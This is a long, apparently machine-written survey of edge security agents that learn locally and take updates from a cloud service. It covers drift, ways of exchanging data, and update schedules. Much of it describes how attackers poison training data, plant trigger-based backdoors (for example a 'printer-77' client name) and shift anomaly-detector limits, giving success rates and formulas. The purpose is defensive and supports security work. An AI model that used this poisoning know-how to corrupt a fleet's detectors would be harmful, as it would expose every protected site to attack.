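# Security agents that learn at the edge and update from the cloud: how to run the exchange and keep it from being poisoned

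## What learning security agents are and why they update from a central service

A learning security agent is software that watches a computer, a network or a machine for signs of attack, responds largely on its own, and changes its behaviour as new data come in. An edge agent runs close to what it protects, for example on a laptop, a factory gateway or a vehicle. Edge agents usually work with a central service, a cloud system that collects what the agents send, trains or assembles updates, and distributes them. An update is anything an agent installs that changes its behaviour, such as a new model, a set of detection rules or a collection of documents it consults.

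It makes sense for a security agent to make decisions on the device. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, points out that a criminal who takes control of a moving car leaves seconds or less for a response, and that capable malware may begin by jamming or faking the link to a remote monitoring centre. An agent that needed permission over that link would be useless during such an attack.

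### One cycle of an edge agent

Suppose an agent on the gateway of a small factory reads the connection logs and detects that a maintenance laptop has begun to probe every controller in the building. It classifies this as hostile scanning because the laptop has never done so before. It chooses between raising an alert, blocking some of the traffic and cutting the laptop off. It cuts the laptop off and checks that the probing has stopped, then records what it detected, what it did and what happened next.

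A NATO research group worked this cycle out in detail between 2016 and 2019, with military vehicles and drones in mind. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, divide the agent's work into five functions:

- *Sensing and world state identification* gathers data about the defended system and about the agent itself, and compares them with stored patterns of trouble.
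- *Planning and action selection* draws candidate responses from a repertoire, then trims them to fit the agent's goals and the machine's configuration.
- *Action execution* carries out the plan and monitors both whether each step ran and whether the surroundings changed as intended.
- *Collaboration and negotiation* lets the agent consult other agents, a command centre or a human operator.
- *Learning* feeds the results back into the agent's stored knowledge.

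The architecture stores experience for learning as episodes, each of which is a sequence of actions and observations with a score for how good the resulting situation was. In one example, the agent finds an unexpected file, deletes it and confirms that it is gone, but still observes traffic to the enemy's command server afterward, and the episode scores −0.09. The simplest way to learn is to look up a past episode that began the same way and repeat what worked. For example, an agent that has just taken actions 13 and 76 and wants a score of at least 0.75 finds an episode that began with those actions, continued with actions 6 and 52, and scored 0.83. It then takes actions 6 and 52. A more ambitious alternative is a neural network that predicts the value of each possible next action.

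Kott and colleagues leave open how much an agent should learn in the field. They describe one agent that does not learn during a mission and relies on what its owners loaded beforehand, another that learns only to report on new malware while its own behaviour stays fixed, and a third that changes its goals and policies as it fights. They also observe that training makes an agent a different agent, so somebody needs a new way to certify it. Every update creates the same certification problem.

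An agent cut off from headquarters still sends its question, such as whether to delete an application that behaves suspiciously in a sandbox (a sealed test area). If an authenticated answer arrives, the agent checks that it can comply, acts and reports back. If none arrives, it decides alone. It may take destructive actions only on its own computer and within set rules of engagement. It may still break the computer it defends, which is an openly accepted risk of the architecture.

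Kott does not think either side can manage alone. The remote centre is more capable but may be unreachable, while the local agent is always present but malware may overpower it. He also expects little from a human taking control during an incident, because events move too fast. Supervisors do better to change the agent's goals and constraints when there is time, or to give it more training examples, which amounts to sending it updates. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) describes a working prototype from 2021 that responded to an attack with a defensive action, although the attack had to be indicated to it first.

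### Three kinds of model

The part of an agent that learns is usually a classifier, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or a language model.

A classifier labels a file, web domain or network connection as harmless or hostile. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, detects the throwaway domain names that malware generates by algorithm to find its command server. A fixed rule attached to the classifier, rather than the classifier itself, chooses the response.

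A reinforcement-learning policy goes further and maps the state of a network to an action. It learns this mapping by trial and error, normally in simulation, where it receives rewards for keeping services running. *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains such policies to isolate infected machines, reset them, patch them and bring them back.

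Language-model agents read logs and alerts as text, reason about them in words, and call tools such as a scanner or a firewall command. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) give one such agent the whole job of responding to an incident. According to *COHORT* (2026), which sorts defensive agents by their degree of autonomy, language models are attractive because they can explain their actions and carry over to new networks, whereas reinforcement-learning policies are opaque and transfer badly. Language models also have weaknesses, including arithmetic and writing the precise commands that a network device will accept. Peng and colleagues therefore combine the two, using a language model that plans and calls reinforcement-learning agents as tools. In simulated attacks on a cloud network, the combination kept network availability 68.5% higher than competing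 algorithms did.

Products on sale in late 2026 act without a person, but mostly within narrow limits. Ordinary security tools have long blocked suspicious connections and quarantined files by themselves, as Kott concedes, but the range of decisions has changed. *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, an undated summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described a field that was still mainly about detection, with reinforcement-learning defenders that were "still rudimentary". By July 2026 the security company Blackpoint Cyber had a generally available agent that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own, though only high-confidence ones, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, a design guide from November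 2026, recommends agents that act under governance. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, is not satisfied with the evidence and wants AI agents to pass four practical tests before they may even close an alert. The long campaigns of response and recovery that the NATO group imagined still seem to exist mostly in prototypes and simulations.

### Why a frozen model decays

A detector learns what hostile and harmless things looked like when it was trained. Both then change, which is called concept drift. Some of this drift is deliberate. *Trident* (2026) reports that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, which lets them find out what defenders can catch before release.

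Researchers were slow to see how much this matters, because the usual way of testing hides it. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, which is near the share in the wild. They scored two well-known detectors by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a detector both catches most malware and raises few false alarms. In the customary test, which shuffles all three years together before it splits them into training and test sets, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. The shuffling lets a detector train on close relatives of the malware it will meet in the test, including relatives from its future. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained on 2014 alone and tested month by month on 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. These figures are the area under the monthly curve, which the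 paper defines for N months as

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [F1(month k) + F1(month k+1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1.

A model that made no errors over time would score 1. The mix of apps also affects the score. With 90% malware in both the training and test sets, the weaker detector scored 0.96 even in proper time order, a result that reflects the test's mix of apps more than the detector's quality.

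Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, repeated the exercise over a much longer span, using just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four standard models on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year as a baseline, and tested on all later apps. One of the four models, LightGBM, shown in the table, is a widely used method built from decision trees.

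| Test apps from | Best F1 of the four models | Malware that LightGBM missed | Harmless apps that LightGBM flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013–14 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.6% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The last column shows that false alarms fell as the model aged, so an owner who judged it by complaints would have thought it was improving. The F1 averages hide large swings from year to year, and they depend on the share of malware in each year's sample, which varied. The miss rate is safer to quote because it does not depend on that share.

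Decay is not always so steep. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the established EMBER classifier's F1 score on Windows malware fell from 0.948 to 0.905 between mid-2023 and late 2024. Language-model agents may decay even less. In *Moirae* (2026), a conventional Android detector's accuracy dropped from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021, while an agent system with no special training stayed between about 87% and 92%. This result may overstate the agents' resistance to decay, because a language model in use in 2026 has probably read text written after those apps appeared, which is the kind of future knowledge Pendlebury and colleagues set out to exclude. Even with that possible advantage, the agent system caught only about 77% of the malware from 2021.

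A learned model can also decay without an attacker. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector for industrial equipment whose false alarms rose to three or four an hour on later data, and lists worn parts, ageing sensors and changed operating conditions among the causes. Recalibration did not restore the detector's ability to detect attacks, and retraining remained the most reliable option. Cloud networks change faster than factories. Peng and colleagues cite 11,089 container moves within 12 hours at Alibaba. A policy that takes a fixed list of machines as input often needs retraining when that list changes.

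Retraining does not fully solve the problem either. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, found that even retrained classifiers may not stay consistent over time.

### Why agents pool what they see

An agent could in principle retrain itself on its own experience, but it has very little. The malware that Haque and colleagues collected includes 1,380 families and more than 150,000 other samples, roughly two in every five, that their labelling tool could not place in any family. If a new strain reaches one device in 5,000 in its first week, a lone agent will almost certainly not encounter it, and will have only one example if it does. A fleet of 200,000 devices would collect about forty.

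A lone agent also has no outside source to correct its mistakes. It can monitor its own accuracy and retrain when that drops, but *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that this method is no more reliable than the detector whose decline it is supposed to measure. If the agent mistakes malware for harmless software, it records the malware as harmless. According to *Trident*, the most common remedy is to have experts label a selection of new samples and retrain on those. This works, but expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to pay for it once and share the result with every device.

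The agents send up what they see, in one of several forms, and the central service sends back an update better than any of them could have made alone. This arrangement also gives an attacker one place from which to reach every device. An attacker who breaks into a single gateway controls only that gateway, but one who corrupts the training data or the update reaches the whole fleet through its own delivery system. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own design, where the central planner could become a single point of failure or a target for falsified observations, and they leave it for others to solve.

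### Poisoning, backdoors and the harm they do

Poisoning means corrupting training data, model changes or shared intelligence about attacks so that the resulting system misbehaves. For example, a hundred gateways might upload records of network connections, each labeled harmless or hostile. An attacker who controls three of the gateways could label port scans (probes for open entry points) as harmless. If enough of these records get through, the next model will fail to flag port scans on all hundred gateways. This attack is crude, and anyone who tests the model on port scans will notice it.

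A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker uploads records of many kinds of hostile connection, all labelled harmless, and gives each the same odd detail, such as the client name "printer-77". The model learns to treat connections with that name as harmless. This hidden behaviour is the backdoor, and the name is its trigger. Ordinary traffic does not contain the name, so the model performs as well on it as before. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the attacker later sends 200 hostile connections with the name and the model passes 190, the rate is 95%.

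To keep records private, federated learning has each gateway compute how the numbers inside the model should change to fit its own records, then upload only that change. The central service combines the changes, in the simplest case by averaging them, and sends the new model to every gateway. Because the records stay on the gateways, the central service can no longer search them for forgeries, and the three bad gateways can write the printer-77 rule directly into the changes they send.

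A poisoned agent can harm its owner in three ways. It can miss attacks, as in the examples above. It can block legitimate activity. For example, a model that has learned to classify a hospital's prescription server as hostile will cut it off at every site, and the attacker need not touch the server. It can also use its privileges against its owner. An agent that can delete software, end connections and run commands has many more privileges to abuse than a classifier that only produces labels. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), a security framework for AI agents, likens a compromised agent to an insider who holds valid credentials and works at machine speed.

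Defensive agents may even have the power to disable one another. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (2019) describes an imagined intrusion second by second. Malware enters a device after a tenth of a second, and at 28 seconds the defending agent quarantines or destroys the code of another agent that has been compromised. A defending agent with a poisoned model could do the same to healthy agents just as quickly.

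## Choosing what is learned on the device, what in the cloud, and how often they synchronise

Suppose a company runs 10,000 gateway agents at factories, clinics and warehouses, and an attacker has taken control of 100 of them. Those 100 are lost for now under any design. The attacker can use them to harm the other 9,900 only if something they send to the central service can reach the others in an update. The damage they can do therefore depends on where the learning takes place, what the agents send and how often they install updates.

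### What has to run on the device

A decision belongs on the device if an answer from elsewhere would arrive too late. *Think Fast* (2025), which pairs a small detector on a gateway with a remote language model, splits the total delay into three parts:

T = T(local detector) + T(transmission) + T(language model)

The first part usually takes milliseconds, the second depends on the network, and the third is normally the longest. A gateway that has to cut off a laptop that is scanning the network has time for only the first, but a written analysis of what the laptop was doing can wait for the other two.

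Connected cars face stricter limits. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, designs a defence for cars that broadcast their position, speed and braking to one another ten times a second. A forged message about a car braking hard ahead can make a real car brake. Digital signatures do not prevent this, because a signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. With a new message every 100 milliseconds, Medam divides the work among three places:

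- *In the vehicle*, an agent has less than 10 milliseconds. It checks the message's certificate and timestamp, compares the claimed position with the car's own radar, lidar and cameras, and scores how unusual the message is. It then accepts the message, drops it, holds it for review or passes it to the roadside. In doubtful cases it passes the message on, because dropping a real braking warning could cause a crash.
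- *At the roadside*, a unit has 10 to 50 milliseconds to compare what several vehicles observe. If other cars detect nothing where a message places a car, that car is probably invented. A suspicious message about an urgent hazard still goes through if at least one independent vehicle confirms the hazard.
- *In the cloud*, a central service combines model changes from the whole fleet and sends back a signed new model, over minutes to hours.

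The vehicle and the roadside unit, not the cloud, judge individual messages. Medam estimates that the round trip from vehicle to cloud takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which can exceed the 100-millisecond cycle, while the vehicle and the roadside unit together need at most 60 milliseconds. Where there is no roadside unit, the vehicle holds doubtful messages and shares its observations with nearby cars.

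Medam states that the paper contains no simulation or empirical results, so the times in this architecture are untested targets. The roadside figure is based on a technology blog. The confirmation rule also looks weak, because an attacker who controls two cars could forge a hazard with one and confirm it with the other. The basic division of labour is more convincing, because it depends only on the message rate and the network delay.

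Designers can divide the learning in a similar way. In *SoK*, a survey of security for AI on edge devices, Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) point out that initial training often needs more computing power than such devices have. They describe a hybrid in which the centre trains the model and each device then tunes it on private data. For the gateways, this suggests that the central service should learn what attacks look like, because the same attacks recur at many sites, while each gateway learns what is normal at its own site. If an attacker corrupts one gateway's model of normal traffic, the damage stays on that gateway.

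### Four forms of exchange

In the simplest arrangement, the agents download updates and send nothing back. The central service trains on samples that it collects or buys. No customer's records leave the site, and the attacker's 100 gateways cannot influence the model. The drawback is that the central service receives no data on what the fleet encounters.

A download-only agent works as well as before when its connection fails, although it misses later updates. Products that consult the cloud during a scan can become much less effective. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) compared 20 consumer security products online and offline, using 10,000 malware samples. On average, scans detected 96.8% of the samples online and 91.2% offline. Microsoft's product fell from 98.1% to 89.2% and Panda's from 88.2% to 56.1%, while five products detected exactly as much offline as online. All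 20 products had just installed their latest updates, so the test measured only the loss of live cloud lookups. A gateway that had been offline for months would also be running an outdated model. False alarms can rise offline too, because the product can no longer check a file against the cloud's list of harmless files.

Writing for Google Cloud, Meyer and Larmanjat (2026) advise in *Disconnected but resilient* that an agent that normally uses a large cloud model should switch to a smaller local one when the connection fails, and keep a local store of documents. They also want owners to be able to patch or halt a rogue agent that is offline, but do not explain how.

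#### Uploading data

The second form sends data up for central training, either raw or filtered. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) gives an example of filtering. On 24 October 2017 a user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like a Flash update but was newly released ransomware. The antivirus program on the computer flagged the file as suspicious and sent a description of it to the cloud. The models there also rated it suspicious, but not enough to block it. The cloud service then instructed the computer to lock the file, upload it and wait. The service processed the file within a few seconds.

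The same approach is now a standard feature that blocks new malware within seconds, according to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*. Customers can limit what they share by turning off file submission, which leaves Microsoft only the description to analyse, or by turning off cloud protection, which leaves only the models on the device.

Uploaded data are the easiest thing for the central service to inspect. It can open a file, run it in a sandbox and have an expert relabel it, regardless of the sender's label. The attacker's 100 gateways can still upload forgeries, but the service can examine them.

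Hasan, Alotaibi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Threat Intelligence at the Edge Devices*, propose that devices send only suspicious traffic and log changes. They leave a practical demonstration to future work. This filtering saves bandwidth and keeps routine records private, but it can also hide the device's mistakes. If a device's model mistakes an attack for harmless traffic, the central service never receives the example it most needs. Uploading a small random sample of ordinary records as well would reduce this problem.

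*A Cloud-Driven Support Layer for Enhancing Distributed IDS in IoT Networks* (Funchal, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that sends even less. Its agents, running on small Raspberry Pi computers, reported figures such as their accuracy, errors and processor load. The cloud returned two thresholds for each agent. One set how confident the agent must be to decide alone, and the other set how strongly its neighbours must vote for "attack" before it accepts their verdict. Every agent's accuracy fell at first, because the cloud learned by trying different thresholds. It then stabilised or recovered, to nearly 90% for one agent and about 80% for another. An agent the researchers had deliberately made weak began to improve only after about 600 exchanges.

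Reports like these reveal little about a site, but the central service cannot check them. They also include accuracy, which the test agents could calculate because they were reading recorded traffic with known labels, but a gateway in the field has no such labels.

#### Uploading model changes

The third form is federated learning, which is more private than uploading the records but does not keep them secret. Wingarz and colleagues describe how an attacker who can see a model update can start with dummy records and adjust them until they would produce the same update. The dummy records then resemble the real ones, sometimes down to individual pixels or words.

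A technique called secure aggregation prevents this by masking each change, so the central service can read only the combined result. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, point out that the central service can then no longer examine individual changes for signs of tampering. Inspection is difficult even without masking, because a model change is a long list of numbers, and one from an unusual but honest factory may look much like one from an attacker.

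If the central service simply averages the changes from all 10,000 gateways, each counts for one ten-thousandth of the result. But an attacker who has captured 100 gateways can multiply their changes by 100, so the average contains the malicious change at full strength. Even a single participant can sometimes poison a model in one round, according to Wingarz and colleagues. The central service can respond with aggregation rules that discard or limit outlying changes.

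Federated learning can also be slow to take in what one site has observed, because only some devices take part in each round. Chiu (2026), in *AoI-Guided Client Selection for Robust and Timely Federated Intrusion Detection*, simulated 50 devices, 10 of which the server selected in each round. Chiu defined the age of a device's information at round t as

A(t) = t − s,

where s is the last round in which the device successfully contributed. With random selection on one set of network attacks, the average age was about 6 rounds and the peak was 29. If the gateways trained once a day in this way, the central service could go four weeks without hearing from a site that had met a new attack.

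Selecting the devices with the oldest information first cut the average age to about 3 rounds and the peak to about 7, but detection hardly changed, with an F1 score of 0.655 against 0.654. In a test on another dataset, with poisoned devices and a robust aggregation rule, false alarms rose from 16% to 22% under a mixed policy that also considered how useful each device was. Fresh information is valuable when attacks are changing quickly, but these results do not show that freshness alone improves a detector.

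#### Sharing indicators, rules and documents

The fourth form is shared threat intelligence, which can be as small as one bad address or file hash. An agent can apply such an indicator at once, without training, and a person can read it. However, an indicator covers only threats that somebody has already seen, and attackers can change addresses quickly. An agent that goes offline keeps its last list, which soon becomes outdated. Indicators reveal little about the site that reports them beyond the fact that somebody attacked it.

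Language-model agents can use longer documents in the same way. In the design by Hasan and colleagues, the central language model takes new threat reports as input instead of being retrained on them. This makes both learning and poisoning almost immediate. If the central service accepts a false report from the attacker's gateways, all 10,000 agents could act on it within minutes.

The table compares the four forms.

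| | Download only | Data upload | Model-change upload | Indicators, rules and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Nothing leaves the site | Some or all records leave | Records stay, but changes can leak them | Little leaves, mainly news of attacks |
| Upload bandwidth | None | High for raw data, low after filtering | Depends on how much of the model the devices train | Very low |
| Speed of learning | Slow, and blind to the fleet's experience | Seconds for one file, longer for retraining | One or more training rounds | Minutes, with no training |
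| Work when offline | Continues with the last model | Continues without cloud verdicts | Continues, and can go on learning locally | Continues with an ageing list |
| Central inspection | Nothing to inspect | Good, because the evidence itself arrives | Poor, and worse with secure aggregation | Items are readable, but their truth is harder to check |

A company can combine these forms. Medam's vehicles, for example, send both model changes and reports of new threats. For the 10,000 gateways, filtered data are better wherever law and contracts allow the company to collect them, because it can then examine the evidence behind a strange result. Model changes make more sense where records must not leave the site, as in a hospital.

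### What each update costs to send

Suppose the gateways run a 4 GB language model. Sending a new copy to all 10,000 of them means transferring 40 TB. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model without replacing it, might be 40 MB, or 0.4 TB for the whole fleet. On a 10-megabit connection, a gateway needs about 53 minutes to download the full model and 32 seconds to download the adapter. Daily updates would add up to 14,600 TB a year for full models and 146 TB for adapters.

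The practical choice is therefore to send adapters for frequent updates and a new full model only occasionally. An adapter's small size doesn't make it safer, because its purpose is to change how the agent behaves. An adapter also works properly only with the model version the central service trained it for, so the company has to know which version each gateway is running.

Federated learning adds traffic in the other direction. If every gateway trains the whole model and uploads its changes uncompressed, each round adds another 40 TB. *EdgeDetect* (2026) reduces this by keeping only the sign of each number in the change, which takes one bit instead of 32. In its experiment, traffic per round fell from 450 MB to 14 MB while accuracy remained at 98.0%. The same ratio would shrink the fleet's adapter changes from 0.4 TB to 12.5 GB.

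### How often to update

Frequent updates shorten the time that the fleet spends without a defence against a new threat. If the central service releases an update every I days and holds each one for H days of testing, a threat that appears at a random moment waits on average

W = I/2 + H

days for its defence, not counting the time to find and label examples. The holding time H is also the time in which somebody can catch a bad update before the fleet installs it.

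| Release interval | Holding time | Average wait for a defence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 4.5 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 1.5 days |
| 1 hour | 1 day | about 1 day |
| 1 hour | none | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 7 days | 7.5 days |

Moving from weekly to daily releases saves three days. Moving from daily to hourly saves less than half a day unless the company also drops the one-day test. If it keeps the test, it will have 24 candidate updates waiting at any time. Very frequent releases therefore create pressure to test less. They also make a bad update harder to undo. If a backdoor takes three days to discover, a weekly schedule will usually have produced no further updates by then, while an hourly schedule will have produced 72, each of which may build on the poisoned one.

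Software developers face a similar choice when they install packages written by others. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten attacks on such packages and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided them. In September 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing package updates (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026). Waiting works for public packages because security companies and other users examine them in the meantime. A private model for 10,000 gateways has no outside examiners, so waiting achieves little unless the company uses the time to test the model.

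How much the fleet loses by updating less often depends on how quickly attacks change. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) sorted samples from five Android malware families by date, divided them into batches of 50, and trained classifiers to tell one family from another. The highest average accuracy was 84% without retraining and 97% with retraining on every batch.

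They also tried retraining only when the data changed. One of their methods for detecting change, which needs no labels, clusters the samples in each pair of neighbouring batches and measures how cleanly the clusters separate. It signals a change if that measure shifts by more than a set amount from one pair to the next. With this trigger, the model that had scored 97% scored about 95%, with over 58% fewer retrainings.

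The researchers acknowledge that they tuned the models on the test data, so these accuracies are optimistic. The samples end in 2020, and telling malware families apart is a different task from telling malware from harmless software. The comparison still suggests that a fleet can skip many scheduled updates with little loss of accuracy. However, if uploaded data triggers retraining, the attacker's 100 gateways could send odd samples to provoke it at a time that suits the attacker.

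Retraining can also help remove poison, but only if the later data are clean. Wingarz and colleagues note that a model gradually recovers once poisoned contributions stop, so an attacker who relies on poisoned data has to stay active through the later stages of training. The fleet remains exposed until the model has recovered.

An owner can set different intervals for different kinds of update. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes two update schedules for Defender for Endpoint. Software and driver updates come monthly, after weeks of testing, because they can affect the kernel, the core of the operating system. Detection updates can come several times a day, too often for such long testing, so Microsoft keeps them out of the kernel to limit the damage from an error. Microsoft also says customers can apply these daily updates less often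 on critical servers.

The gateway company could follow the same principle by sending indicators hourly with an expiry date, adapters weekly and full models a few times a year. Updates that can change more would then get more testing. The hourly indicators would need strict limits on what they can block, because nobody would have time to study them first.

Designers must also choose how often agents report. Funchal and colleagues let an agent report after a fixed number of samples, or earlier if it asks its neighbours for help too often. An agent that takes one sample a second and reports every 1,000 samples would report about every 17 minutes. At that rate, the 600 exchanges that their weak agent needed would take about a week. More frequent reports would shorten this, but they would use more bandwidth and each would draw on fewer samples.

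### Where an attacker can write into the exchange

The attacker has other ways in besides the 100 gateways. Medam identifies a different threat on each link of the vehicle design: between vehicle and roadside, the vehicle may be compromised; between roadside and cloud, threat reports may be tampered with; and on the way back, the model may be poisoned. Sen and Dasgupta add that a compromised update server can spread malicious code widely, even if every device and all the training data are sound.

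The access an attacker needs also depends on the form of exchange. An attacker can poison uploaded data just by influencing what a gateway records, for example by sending it misleading traffic. The attacker has to control the gateway's training software to write a malicious model change directly. A download-only fleet has no upload to corrupt, but the other four entry points remain. The table follows the exchange from the device to the central service and back, and shows how much of the fleet of 10,000 a successful attack would reach.

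| Entry point | What the attacker writes | Access needed | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Changes to the local model, rules or settings | Control of the gateway, through stolen credentials, a software flaw or physical access | The captured gateways only, here 100 |
| Upload | False records, model changes or indicators | Influence over what a gateway records, or control of the gateway for direct model changes | Up to 10,000, if the forgery survives screening and testing |
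| Training | Altered training data, labels, code or starting model | Access to the central service's training systems, or to an outside source that it trusts | Up to 10,000, if testing misses the change |
| Release | A malicious update marked as approved | An account or signing key that can approve updates | Up to 10,000, or the first group only if a staged release stops it |
| Delivery | A substituted or outdated update | Control of an update server or network path, plus a way past the signature and version checks | From one site to all 10,000, depending on the server or path |

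## Screening the data that agents upload for training

Security data are easy to poison because attackers produce much of what the agents record. When a gateway logs a port scan, the attacker has chosen the size and timing of every packet in the log. Security companies also collect malware from public upload services and from honeypots, which are machines left vulnerable to attract attackers. An attacker can send samples to either without capturing a gateway. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* pointed out in 2012 that a clever adversary may change behaviour to mislead a detector's training as well as to evade the detector.

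The central service needs the data that agents upload, because a model that never trains on recent attacks goes out of date. The service has to remove poisoned records and still keep the first records of new attacks, although both may look unusual.

### Wrong labels

The simplest way to poison a classifier is to give hostile samples a harmless label. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to do this to Gmail's spam filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" so that the next version of the filter would let similar messages through. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, does not say whether any attempt succeeded.

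Attackers can also report harmless things as hostile. Bursztein expects them to do this with any feedback mechanism, and advises against penalising anyone based on such reports alone. A fleet of security agents has the same weakness if a gateway's own verdict becomes the training label.

### Correct labels that do harm

Checking the labels does not stop every attack. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues needed access to only 1% of the training messages to make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. One method was to send spam stuffed with ordinary words. These messages were correctly labeled as spam, but the filter learned from them to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and began to block legitimate mail.

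An attacker can plant a backdoor in a similar way, by writing harmless programs that share an odd pattern and submitting them to a public collection. An expert will correctly label them harmless. If the model learns that the pattern is a sign of harmless software, the attacker can add it to malware to disguise it. In 2021 Giorgio Severi and colleagues demonstrated this attack on malware classifiers without controlling the files' labels.

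An attacker may need to poison very little training data to plant a backdoor. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to classify network flows, which are numerical summaries of connections. They altered a tiny share of the training flows so that an unusual value in one feature would make the network classify an attack as harmless. For brute-force attacks, the backdoor's success rate was 28% when they poisoned 0.001% of the training data, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%.

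Features that measure the time between packets made the most effective triggers, and an attacker can set them just by delaying packets. In tests that combined two features, accuracy on clean flows stayed at about 97%. All the results come from one dataset and one type of model. If the same proportions held for a fleet that uploads a million records a week, 50 poisoned records would be enough.

### Slowly moving the limits of normal

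An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like without needing labels, and raises an alarm when traffic differs too much from it. If the detector keeps learning from new traffic, an attacker can send traffic that is slightly unusual but doesn't raise an alarm, wait for the detector to adjust, and then send traffic that is a little more unusual.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied poisoning attacks on a detector that summarised a network's normal traffic by the few patterns behind most of its variation. The detector normally missed 4% of attacks, but it missed 24% when the attacker had added an average of 10% more traffic to the relevant links during training. A more patient attacker, who raised the volume by 5% each week, had a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks.

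Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can push a simpler detector. It represents each observation as a point, takes the average of the last n points as the centre of normal, and raises an alarm for anything more than a distance r from that centre. The attacker wants it to accept a point outside this limit. The best strategy is to place every poisoned point exactly on the limit, in the direction of the target. If D is how far the centre has moved, measured in multiples of r, then after i poisoned points

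D = i/n.

With n = 1,000, the attacker needs 3,000 points to move the centre by three times r. A detector that never discards old points is much harder to move, because each new point counts for less. For that detector, which starts with n points,

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n),

so the same shift takes at least 19,000 points. But a detector that never forgets also adapts poorly when honest traffic changes.

Both results assume that the attacker supplies all the new points. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of them, the average shift stays below

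ν/(1 − ν)

however long the attack continues. An attacker with 1% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by about 1% of r. Moving it by half of r takes a third of the traffic, and moving it by the whole of r takes half. The limit assumes that honest traffic keeps the same average and that the detector accepts all of it, and a single attack may go further than the average.

The limit is reassuring for a model trained on the whole fleet's traffic, since few attackers could supply a third of it. It is less reassuring for a gateway that learns what is normal at its own site, because one compromised machine in a small clinic could easily produce most of the traffic at night. The gateway should therefore cap the share of its training data that comes from any one machine.

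### Detectors that retrain continuously

A service that retrains often may keep a small sample of its old data and mix it into each new round, instead of reusing all of it. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested what happens when an attacker corrupts that sample. They used 1.1 million network flows, covering harmless traffic and seven kinds of attack, and trained a detector in four rounds, adding two classes in each. After every round, the system stored 1%, 5% or 10% of the flows in each class.

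The detector's accuracy was 99.95% without an attacker. In the first attack, the researchers changed the label of every stored flow, and accuracy fell to 0.5% at all three sample sizes. A detector trained with no stored sample also scored 0.5%, because it had forgotten everything except the last round's attacks. The mislabeled sample was therefore no more useful than having no sample, but any owner would notice such a large drop in accuracy.

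An owner could easily miss the second attack, in which Ariffin and colleagues changed the timing values in some stored flows and labelled those flows harmless. Accuracy was still 99.92% with the smallest sample and 97.76% with the largest, but the attack success rate was between 95% and 100% in six of nine measurements. The other three were above 100%, which is impossible, and the researchers attribute them to a flaw in how they estimated the rate.

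The average F1 score across classes was a better warning sign than accuracy because it gives a rare attack the same weight as ordinary traffic. It fell from 0.996 to 0.968 with the smallest sample and to 0.893 with the largest. Both attacks require write access to the stored sample, which is much harder to get than the ability to send odd traffic. However, poisoned data that passes the first screening ends up in the same sample and is reused in every later round.

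Drift alarms, which signal that the data have changed, may not reveal poisoning. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested them on five models that learn from each record as it arrives. When the researchers flipped labels, none of the alarms coincided with a flipped record. When they added random noise to the records instead, one of the 24 alarms in one run coincided with an altered record. Some models also set off 13 alarms on clean data.

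Flipping 40% of the labels cut one model's accuracy from 90% to 19%, but few attackers could supply that much poisoned data. The test is also of little use for judging three of the five models, because even on clean data they scored exactly what a model would score by always giving the most common label.

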